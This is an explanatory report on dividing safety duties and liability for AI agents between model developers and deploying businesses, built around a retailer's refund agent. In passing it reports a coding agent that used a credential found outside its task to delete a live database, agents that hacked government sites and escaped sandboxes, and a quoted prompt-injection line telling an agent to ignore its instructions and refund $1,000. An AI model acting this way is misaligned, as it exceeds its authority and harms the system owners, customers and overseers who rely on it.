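# Dividing safety duties between AI model developers and the businesses that deploy AI agents, with shipping as a comparison

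## Who builds, deploys and uses an AI agent, and what each can control

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, accounts or software, with limited human approval of each step. An ordinary chatbot can tell a customer how to return a pair of shoes, but an agent can also look up the order, book the courier and issue the refund. Businesses use agents in customer service, marketing, recruitment and programming, and often one company trains the model and another deploys the agent. When an agent does harm, each company can blame the other. Lawmakers, regulators and the companies disagree about who should have to prevent the harm and who should pay for it, and much of the disagreement is about who could have acted to prevent it.

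Four roles come up throughout the debate. The developer trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. The system provider builds a model into a finished agent product. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work in its own operations or for its customers. The user, either an employee of the deployer or a member of the public, gives the agent a request.

Real chains are often longer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also includes platform providers and the makers of outside tools that agents connect to. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates training a model from running it, because a cloud company may run a model that someone else trained. The names for these roles also vary. *Regulating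 autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and "user" for the business that puts it to work.

One company can fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. OpenAI trains the model behind one of them, ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and runs the product. By contrast, HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure the agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a few developers supply the models for many deployers.

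### A refund agent, step by step

A retailer might want an agent on its website to answer customers and issue refunds. Its engineers build the agent on a model that they buy access to through an API, a connection over which their software sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The retailer is so both the system provider and the deployer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds the environment in which the agent runs, and warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool.

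The developer controls training, including what data to use and which behaviour to reward. Anthropic, for instance, puts its Claude models into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. The retailer gets that habit with the model, along with any faults. The retailer controls which model it buys. OpenAI suggests building a prototype with the most capable model and then trying smaller ones to save time and money, though it notes that a decision like approving a refund may benefit from the stronger model. The retailer therefore has some control over the quality of the model, but also a reason to choose a cheaper one.

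The developer and the retailer can each test different things. Before release, the developer can check the model's general abilities, its resistance to attack and its potential for misuse, but it has never seen the retailer's returns policy. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which uses a refund agent as an example, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says the business should design and train the agent around customers' statutory rights and its own terms, such as an extended returns period. The business should also use test results to improve the agent before it goes live. The retailer will find little published evidence to help it. Staufer and colleagues found safety reports about the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they studied.

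The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), changing the model itself is a more reliable way to stop an agent from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content than asking every downstream firm to build its own safeguard. But refusals do little to prevent the refund agent's most likely mistake, which is refunding a customer who already had a refund last week. Paying a refund is an ordinary act, and only the retailer's records can show the earlier payment.

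The retailer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. In it, the retailer might tell the agent to ask for an order number and to accept returns for 30 days. The developer's rules take priority over the retailer's. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which businesses can adapt a model to their purposes within the developer's basic constraints, while users, at the bottom, can neither see nor change the instructions above them.

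A prompt is an unreliable way to enforce an important limit, because the model may misread it or a customer may persuade the model to ignore it. One of OpenAI's diagrams shows such an attack, a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends fixed rules in the surrounding software over instructions to the model. The retailer has most of its control through this software. It chooses the tools, and an agent without a refund tool cannot issue refunds. It sets the permissions, so it can let the agent read the order database but not edit it. It can also set a spending limit in the payment system, such as $100 per refund, which applies whatever text the model produces.

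Above that limit the retailer can require human approval. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable. The software for this is fairly simple. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the agent asks to cancel an order and the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects the request. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, and only the retailer can staff and supervise the review. IMDA advises businesses to track how often staff overrule the agent and how long they take over each case, since a low override rate or very quick responses may mean that staff are approving requests without checking them.

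A customer dealing with a retailer's agent controls very little. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper, discusses a mistake by an agent with authority to buy things. The deployer could have required approval before the agent acted, and the user could have declined to give it purchasing authority. Someone who uses a personal shopping agent has that second safeguard, but a customer asking a retailer's agent for a refund never gave the agent any authority and cannot take it away.

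The retailer and the developer can log different things. The retailer can record the conversation, the refund requests, the approvals and the resulting payments. The developer sees at most the text that goes into and out of its model. A record of the agent requesting a $60 refund does not show whether the customer returned the shoes.

The developer decides when to update or retire a model. OpenAI, for example, announces a retirement date for an old model, recommends a replacement and then stops accepting requests for the old one. On 2 June 2026, it gave notice that it would shut down one image model on 1 December. A retailer whose agent runs on a retiring model has to move it to a new one and test it again, even if the old model gave no trouble. The retailer also makes its own changes to the agent. The CMA expects a business that finds its agent ignoring the returns policy to correct the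 prompts or workflow quickly.

Either company can shut the agent down. The retailer has finer control because it can disable refunds and leave the agent answering questions, though it may not have this option if it bought a finished product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A vendor between the developer and the retailer may also supply the prompt template, the connections to other software and the logs. In their account of HubSpot's Breeze, HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

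### Hosted models and open weights

So far the retailer has used a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. Every request passes through those computers, so after release the developer can see traffic, change the model and cut off access.

Contracts and privacy settings limit how much a developer can see of its model's use. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers with its approval can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their text after processing a request, with some exceptions. Those customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so this choice also moves a safety task from developer to deployer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option between these two, in which automated systems look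 for signs of misuse across related requests and staff learn the type of activity without reading the content.

A developer can also cut off a customer's access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* permit customers to use its services only in line with its usage policy. The suspension clause, as copied on ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' terms, allows Anthropic to suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. This could stop a fraudster who rents a model to run scams. It is a poor remedy when an honest retailer's agent misreads the returns policy, partly because the developer would have trouble noticing the mistake and partly because suspension would take down the whole service.

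A developer that releases a model with open weights gives up all three powers. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Once they are published, anyone can download the model and run a copy. If the retailer runs its copy on its own machines, the developer cannot see the traffic, replace the model or switch it off. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot make the retailer install it. The retailer can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own examples, which may weaken the refusals that the developer built in. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm can do this without knowing how the original model was made. The developer's last chance to prevent harm is therefore before publication, through training, testing and honest documentation.

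For the refund agent, the controls fall out like this:

| Control | Hosted model | Open weights on the retailer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, then the retailer if it fine-tunes |
| Pre-release tests | Developer tests the model, retailer tests the agent | Same, but the retailer must also test its own changes to the model |
| Built-in refusals | Developer | Developer at first; the retailer can alter them |
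| System prompt | Retailer, within the developer's rules | Retailer |
| Tools, permissions and spending limits | Retailer | Retailer |
| Human approval | Retailer | Retailer |
| Logs | Retailer; developer for model traffic, subject to contract | Retailer |
| Model updates | Developer | Retailer |
| Shutdown | Either | Retailer |

Some arrangements fall in between. A cloud company may run an open-weight model for the retailer, and it can then see the traffic and cut it off even though it did not train the model. Or a developer may run the model while its customer runs the sandbox, the sealed-off computing space where the agent carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Security model* for that arrangement makes the customer responsible for securing the sandbox and restricting its network access, and Anthropic does not inspect the customer's work.

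### Safety duties and liability

A safety duty is an obligation to take steps to prevent harm. Liability means having to pay or be punished after harm has occurred. If the law requires the retailer to test its refund agent before launch, the retailer can breach that safety duty without any customer losing money. If the agent wrongly refuses a hundred refunds and the retailer has to compensate the customers, that is liability. The CMA covers both in its guidance. It calls for testing and regular checks, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possible compensation, even where another firm designed the agent.

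Several parties can share responsibility for a single failure. CoSAI gives the example of a customer chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack that inserts malicious instructions into the text a model reads. It holds the model's developer responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting what the developer knew. It holds the cloud platform responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application's builder for checking inputs and restricting access to data. It holds the deployer responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for planning how to respond to failures. This division of duties does not determine who compensates the people whose data leaked.

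Three legal terms help explain who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against harm that a person or company should have foreseen. Reed and colleagues similarly describe responsibility for human agents and for machines as depending on what was foreseeable and what precautions somebody took. Strict liability makes a company pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable care, though the injured person must still connect the harm to something the rule covers, such as a defective product. Wang and colleagues explain that in product liability, an injured person can recover from any firm in the chain of sale, and the firms then settle among themselves who bears the cost. An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the developer indemnifies the retailer against a certain kind of claim, the customer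 can still sue the retailer, which can then recover those losses from the developer.

Merchant shipping is a useful comparison because there, too, different parties own, run, crew and certify a dangerous machine. Since 1998 the ISM Code, the mandatory international rules on managing ships safely, has required one named company to be responsible for running each ship safely. Inspectors and accident investigators have since built up a long record of the results.

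There is no such agreement on whom to name for AI agents. Some people hold the model developer mainly responsible, others hold the deploying business mainly responsible, and others divide the duties according to what each company controls.

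## The case for holding the model developer mainly responsible

Supporters of developer responsibility point first to the developer's control over training. Suppose a refund agent's model tends to invent store policies when it is uncertain of the answer. The retailer can add a warning to the prompt or have staff check the replies, but if the model is hosted, only the developer can retrain it to stop. The fix then reaches every business that uses the model, which may cost less in total than having each business build its own safeguard.

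The developer also knows more than a retailer about how its model fails, because it tested the model before release and hears about problems from many customers, while the retailer sees only its own problems. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the leading AI companies employ much of the top technical talent and that society relies heavily on them to discover what their own models might do. An injured customer knows least of all. In a 1944 California case over an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. For similar reasons, Pearson's law journal comment (2026) would shield end users of AI from negligence claims altogether.

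A developer can also spread the cost of claims across its customers. One that pays $20 million a year in claims and has 200,000 business customers can recover the money by charging each an average of $100 more a year, while a single $2 million claim could close a small retailer. The difference in ability to pay is greater for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group wrote for state legislatures, includes a finding that the worst failures could do more damage than any one victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure.

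Without a legal rule, deployers may bear the cost anyway. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability from the think tank Interface, says that deployers often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power when they sign contracts. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

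### Negligence, strict liability and autonomy

People who agree that the developer should pay still disagree about what an injured person should have to prove. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with reservations. It is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Some stricter rules would apply if software counted as a product, but no state court has clearly settled whether it does.

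Ramakrishnan's first reason for preferring negligence is its breadth. He writes about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most agents run on, which can do harm that product law would miss because nobody sold anything. A developer might run a dangerous agent inside its own company, fail to stop thieves from copying the weights, or give the weights away. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these. It also covers a developer that carelessly entrusts a very dangerous model to the wrong customer, even if the model works as designed.

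But negligence law requires people to take care against causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and this limit matters a great deal for business agents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless, and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer could recover nothing from the developer or anyone else. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. That duty would cover the fraudulent sales agent, but probably not a refund agent that muddles two orders. He also suggests a duty based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties, which might cover both.

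His other reform deals with proof. Most of the evidence of what a developer did or failed to do is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff could usually find enough of it after an egregious failure, but the expense might lower the settlement or deter the plaintiff from suing. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who showed that the model had clearly malfunctioned could go to a jury with no further evidence of carelessness. In a tougher version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

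Negligence applies to anyone whose activity poses a foreseeable risk, so a retailer that ignored an obvious fault in its agent could also be liable. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore more about the duties developers have than about making them pay instead of deployers.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan cites his *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper on strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, as one of the main alternatives to negligence. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil would treat the most advanced AI similarly. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, and there may not be one when the technology is poorly understood. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look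 for precautions nobody has thought of yet, and to hold the model back if it finds none.

The punitive damages are meant to make the developer account for disasters too large for it to pay for. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, but the company would go bankrupt before paying $1 trillion, so ordinary damages make it account for only a fraction of that $100 million. Now suppose the same release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company would face an expected cost of $100 million. However, setting that sum requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which would be hard for a jury, and $10 billion would itself bankrupt many companies.

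The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill also relies on strict liability, but only for frontier developers and only for catastrophes, so it would not cover a refund agent's mistakes.

Interface would make responsibility depend on how independently the agent works. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and the company behind the self-driving system is responsible instead. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim quickly and can then pursue whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

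Interface sorts agents into five levels along the same lines. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to the developers and integrators who made the agent's more advanced decisions possible. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developers and providers bear more of the liability because the user has little control.

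This comparison fits a finished product better than the refund agent. A passenger cannot change how a self-driving car brakes, but the retailer decides whether its agent may pay refunds without approval. If a business became less liable as its agent became more autonomous, the retailer could reduce its liability by removing human approval. Interface also divides everyone into developers and users, which makes it hard to place a retailer that builds its own agent on another company's model.

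### Washington's turn to liability

American politicians took up these arguments in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other outside systems. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee questioned researchers and lawyers about such attacks and about how to apply liability to developers (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, compared agents to any other product and said that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) has the fullest account.

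Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers. He said victims could already sue under state tort law, and that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices was another possible basis for legal action. He was less hopeful about criminal hacking law, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a test lawmakers wrote with human hackers in mind. Most Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Andy Kim, its senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments from the companies would not be enough.

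The Trump administration would rather keep AI safe through liability lawsuits than through new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The day before the hearing, Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed a list of safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

A preference for lawsuits leaves open the question of whom to sue. Stanciuc reported that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents at all, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to fights over who pays. If the White House wants liability to replace regulation, Congress or the courts will have to decide how to divide it.

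### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced on 29 September. In a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argued that the prospect of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety. The senators wrote the bill largely with chatbots in mind, and its findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. But its definition of an AI system is wide enough to include business agents, and its definition of harm includes financial injury, which negligence law usually doesn't cover.

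The AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it the day after the hearing. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the bill's separate tests for developers and for operators, the bill's word for deployers.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
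|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, serious emotional distress | Damage or loss from hacking by an AI agent |
| Developer is liable if | It was careless in design or warnings, broke an express warranty, or supplied a dangerously defective system, however careful it was | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
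| Deployer is liable if | It substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or the developer cannot be made to pay | It knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| Type of liability | Civil | Criminal and civil |
| Who can bring a case | Injured people, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | State attorneys general and the US Attorney General can prosecute |

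The AI LEAD Act would let many deployers out of a lawsuit early. Suppose a customer sues both the retailer and the model's developer over a faulty agent. Under section 302, the court must dismiss the retailer at the retailer's request if the developer is in the case and within the court's jurisdiction, the developer can pay any likely judgment, and the retailer has not substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the retailer can be liable in its place to the same extent, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. If both contributed to the harm, the court can hold each liable for the portion its own conduct caused.

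Section 201 would make a contract term unenforceable if it unreasonably limits the developer's liability for harm under the act. The bill would also make defects easier to prove, because a court could infer one if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not wholly explain it. This is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that the court would infer a defect in the product rather than a lack of care by the developer.

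The obvious weakness is that a careless deployer may escape liability. A retailer might give its agent unlimited authority to pay refunds, without human approval or a check for earlier payments. That is foolish, but it is probably neither a substantial modification nor an intentional misuse, so under the bill alone the retailer could leave the case. Someone might still sue it under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

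The bill also leaves unclear who counts as a developer. The term covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and an AI system can be any application that uses machine learning to make decisions. A retailer whose engineers built its refund agent could be the agent's developer, even though another company trained the model. A business that bought a finished agent and used it as the seller intended could rely on the early exit much more safely. For agents built in-house, the bill may not put the main burden on the model developer.

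The Hawley–Murphy bill makes it easier to hold developers liable than operators. An operator is liable only if it knows what its agent will do, while a developer can be liable for something it should have known. This fits the argument that developers understand their models' abilities better than anyone else. It also exposes them to criminal charges on a test that resembles negligence, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Roll Call reported that Hawley first described the bill as more even, with AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That would be a higher bar for developers, since recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk.

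The third proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that the developers' agents cause, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. One such third party could be a company whose website somebody else's agent has hacked. That company has no contract with the developer and may never find out who deployed the agent, so it perhaps has the best reason, among those the three proposals are meant to help, to want the right to sue the developer.

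The proposals have reached different stages. The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Hawley's news release, which Targeted News Service carried on 1 October 2026, described the Hawley–Murphy bill as announced, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced. Trahan released the CLAIM Act on 7 October as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

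### Foresight, deterrence and open weights

Negligence law limits a developer's duty to foreseeable harm. This addresses a common objection to developer liability, that nobody who trains a general-purpose model can foresee everything customers will do with it. The AI LEAD Act mostly sets the same limit. Even its strict liability clause applies only to a system that is unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

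The objection is strong when the error depends on the retailer's own rules or records. It is much weaker for a general fault, such as obeying instructions hidden in a customer's email, because the developer can expect it in almost any business.

Developers could also limit their liability by approving only certain uses. Under the AI LEAD Act, a use that the developer intended cannot count as modification or misuse by the deployer. If the developer names no intended use, the court infers one from how the developer marketed and distributed the system. Customers would therefore be well protected if the developer advertised its model for any business task. If it instead published a short list of approved uses, some of the risk would shift back to anyone who used the model for something else. Section 201 might not prevent this, since a list of uses is not obviously a limit on liability.

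Another objection is that liability will keep useful models off the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Ramakrishnan makes a more precise argument against strict liability. A model that finds flaws in software can protect millions of people who never pay the developer anything. A developer that has to pay for every attack the model assists, but earns nothing from most of the attacks it prevents, may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. In a negligence case, a court can consider those wider benefits when it judges whether the release was reasonable.

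Supporters of strict liability can reply that a company should not profit from a release while strangers pay for the damage. That seems fair when a product mostly benefits its buyers, but it is less persuasive for the software-security model, whose benefits spread as widely as the harm.

Ramakrishnan is more worried about how liability affects research. If a developer investigates a risk and records its findings, a plaintiff may later use the record to show that the developer knew about the risk. This gives developers a reason not to investigate, or at least not to publish. It also undermines one of the main arguments for holding developers responsible, that they know the most about their models' failures. Ramakrishnan concludes that even well-designed liability rules are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' safety work before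 anything goes wrong. The White House's plan to use lawsuits in place of new rules would leave this problem unsolved.

Open weights raise a different difficulty, because the developer loses control of the model once it publishes them. A negligence claim can still succeed, since the developer chose to release the weights and a careful company might have tested more or kept them private. Holding the developer liable is harder when a customer alters the model. The AI LEAD Act protects a developer from strict liability for harm that a substantial modification alone caused, but a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. People remove the refusal behaviour from open models so routinely that a court might well find the change predictable, and the developer would then lose that defence.

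Even a sound claim is worth little if the developer is abroad or has no money. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction against those that refuse. But an injunction will not remove a model that thousands of businesses have already downloaded. A retailer running such a model could then be held liable in the developer's place under section 302, with a right to recover its losses only from a company that no American court can reach.

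## The case for holding the deploying business mainly responsible

The retailer chose to run the model, connected it to its payment system, decided how closely staff would watch it and kept the money it saved on customer service. People who want deployers to answer for their agents start from these choices, although making the retailer pay in that case may seem harsh.

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much an agent's access matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in late April 2026. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent found a digital key to the company's cloud storage in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the live database. Brinsa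 argues that responsibility should follow the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. PocketOS could not have retrained Claude, but it could have kept the key out of the agent's reach. However, nobody told the agent to delete anything, so the accident is also evidence of a fault in the model or in Cursor's product.

Deployers also need a reason to take care. Suppose a retailer spends $200,000 a year on staff who review its agent's decisions, and the reviewers prevent mistakes that would cost customers $300,000. If the retailer has to compensate its customers, it will keep the reviewers, because dismissing them would save $200,000 and cost $300,000. If the developer pays the compensation, the retailer can dismiss them and save $200,000, minus whatever it loses in goodwill. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care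 when somebody else bears the loss. Spreading the cost of claims across all of a developer's customers, which supporters of developer liability count as an advantage, makes the problem worse. Careful retailers would pay for careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart and charge them accordingly.

The incentive is even stronger with refunds, because a retailer keeps the money when its agent wrongly refuses one. It would be odd to make the developer repay money that the retailer has kept.

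The deployer also knows its customers and the law where they live. In Britain, a shopper who returns faulty goods relies on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, while one who changes their mind about an online order relies on separate regulations from 2013. The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to check regularly that a refund agent's decisions reflect these differences, including those in time limits and amounts due. A business with a marketing agent must make sure that influencers label paid endorsements and that advertised prices include every unavoidable charge. A good model may reproduce these rules accurately, but it won't have facts such as whether a jacket arrived torn, and a developer selling the same model to shops in dozens of countries can't realistically check them.

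### The British regulators

British regulators come close to this view for ordinary business agents. Under the CMA's guidance, first published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does. A business that buys a finished agent should check that the supplier has trained it to comply with consumer law, and may break the law if it doesn't check. The consumer law that the guidance explains is binding, although the guidance itself is not, as the law firm RPC points out in its summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

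The comparison with employees is helpful because employers already answer for people whose minds they can't inspect. In English law, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it chose and supervised that employee carefully. By the same reasoning, a retailer would be responsible for its AI agent even if it bought the model from a reputable developer. But the comparison works less well for a fault in the model itself. Unlike a careless shop assistant, a faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of shops at once, and no single shop can correct it for the others.

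The Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, took a similar position on 8 October. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reported this as a warning to companies that use AI. However, the ICO was announcing enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems, so the remark applies to developers at least as much as to businesses that deploy agents. The ICO had found nobody in breach. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code.

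On 30 October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, published a statement on agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for an individual, and how the regulators will cooperate as more people use them. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) summarised it as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and particularly to the companies that offer them to consumers.

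This supports holding the deployer responsible, but the deployer of a personal agent is often a technology company. Loosemore's example is Muse, from Meta, which is also a large model developer. A rule making the company that offers an agent responsible for it would put the duty on Meta, whether it was acting as developer or deployer. The CMA's March guidance is more directly relevant to a retailer with a refund agent on its website.

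The four regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November. The DRCF (2026) says the letter sets out what the regulators expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. The regulators want those firms to talk to them before launch, and Loosemore quotes their complaint that engagement so far "has not been consistently early or open".

According to *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, an earlier DRCF paper advises businesses to give agents access to data only on a need-to-know basis, as they would with employees. It also advises them to set clear thresholds for when an agent must hand a decision to a person, and to make sure that person does more than rubber-stamp it. A deployer can do all of this without knowing how the developer trained the model.

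The European Union has put some duties of this kind into law. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a refund agent normally would not.

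### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the clearest official support for this position came from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said he would resist describing agents as actors that break loose and have desires of their own. He argued that in many cases where companies had said this happened, the audit trails showed that somebody had instructed the agent to do what it did. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

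The man with the hammer in Ferguson's remarks was a developer, because he was answering a question about OpenAI, which had told Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government website. Hennis notes that Reuters also took the remarks to be about developers that instruct agents, but argues that the same logic applies to any business whose staff instruct an agent. In one of Hennis's examples, a sales team lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and one customer's history disappears. The developer may be at fault for how the agent matches records, but the sales team gave it editing access without a review step and never tested the instruction.

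Ferguson's reasoning is most convincing when the log contains an order to do the harmful thing. It is much less helpful when a retailer tells its agent to approve valid returns and the agent rejects them, because the retailer's instruction was good. Holding the retailer responsible then requires arguing that it should have tested or supervised the agent better, which is a claim about care and has little to do with who was using the tool.

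Ferguson's record on an earlier case is closer to the argument for holding deployers responsible. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that he objected to penalising a developer merely because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive, and warned that doing so could discourage innovation. By the end of 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, had set aside the order. On this view, the agency should pursue the business that posts fake reviews, because that business is the one deceiving customers.

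The FTC has, however, opened an investigation into two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and into METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (Cerrudo, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both developers over possible breaches of consumer protection law. This is compatible with Ferguson's position on Rytr, because Rytr sold a tool that strangers might misuse, while the investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them.

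Ferguson said at a conference that it was too early for new laws, and his remarks are not legally binding. Zweifel-Keegan still expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to work as an unofficial federal standard. Businesses would then need logs showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. For a refund agent, only the retailer could keep these logs.

### Protection for certified developers

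In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect some developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer would qualify for the protection by signing up with one of these bodies and showing that it met a heightened standard of care. Injured people could still sue the customer.

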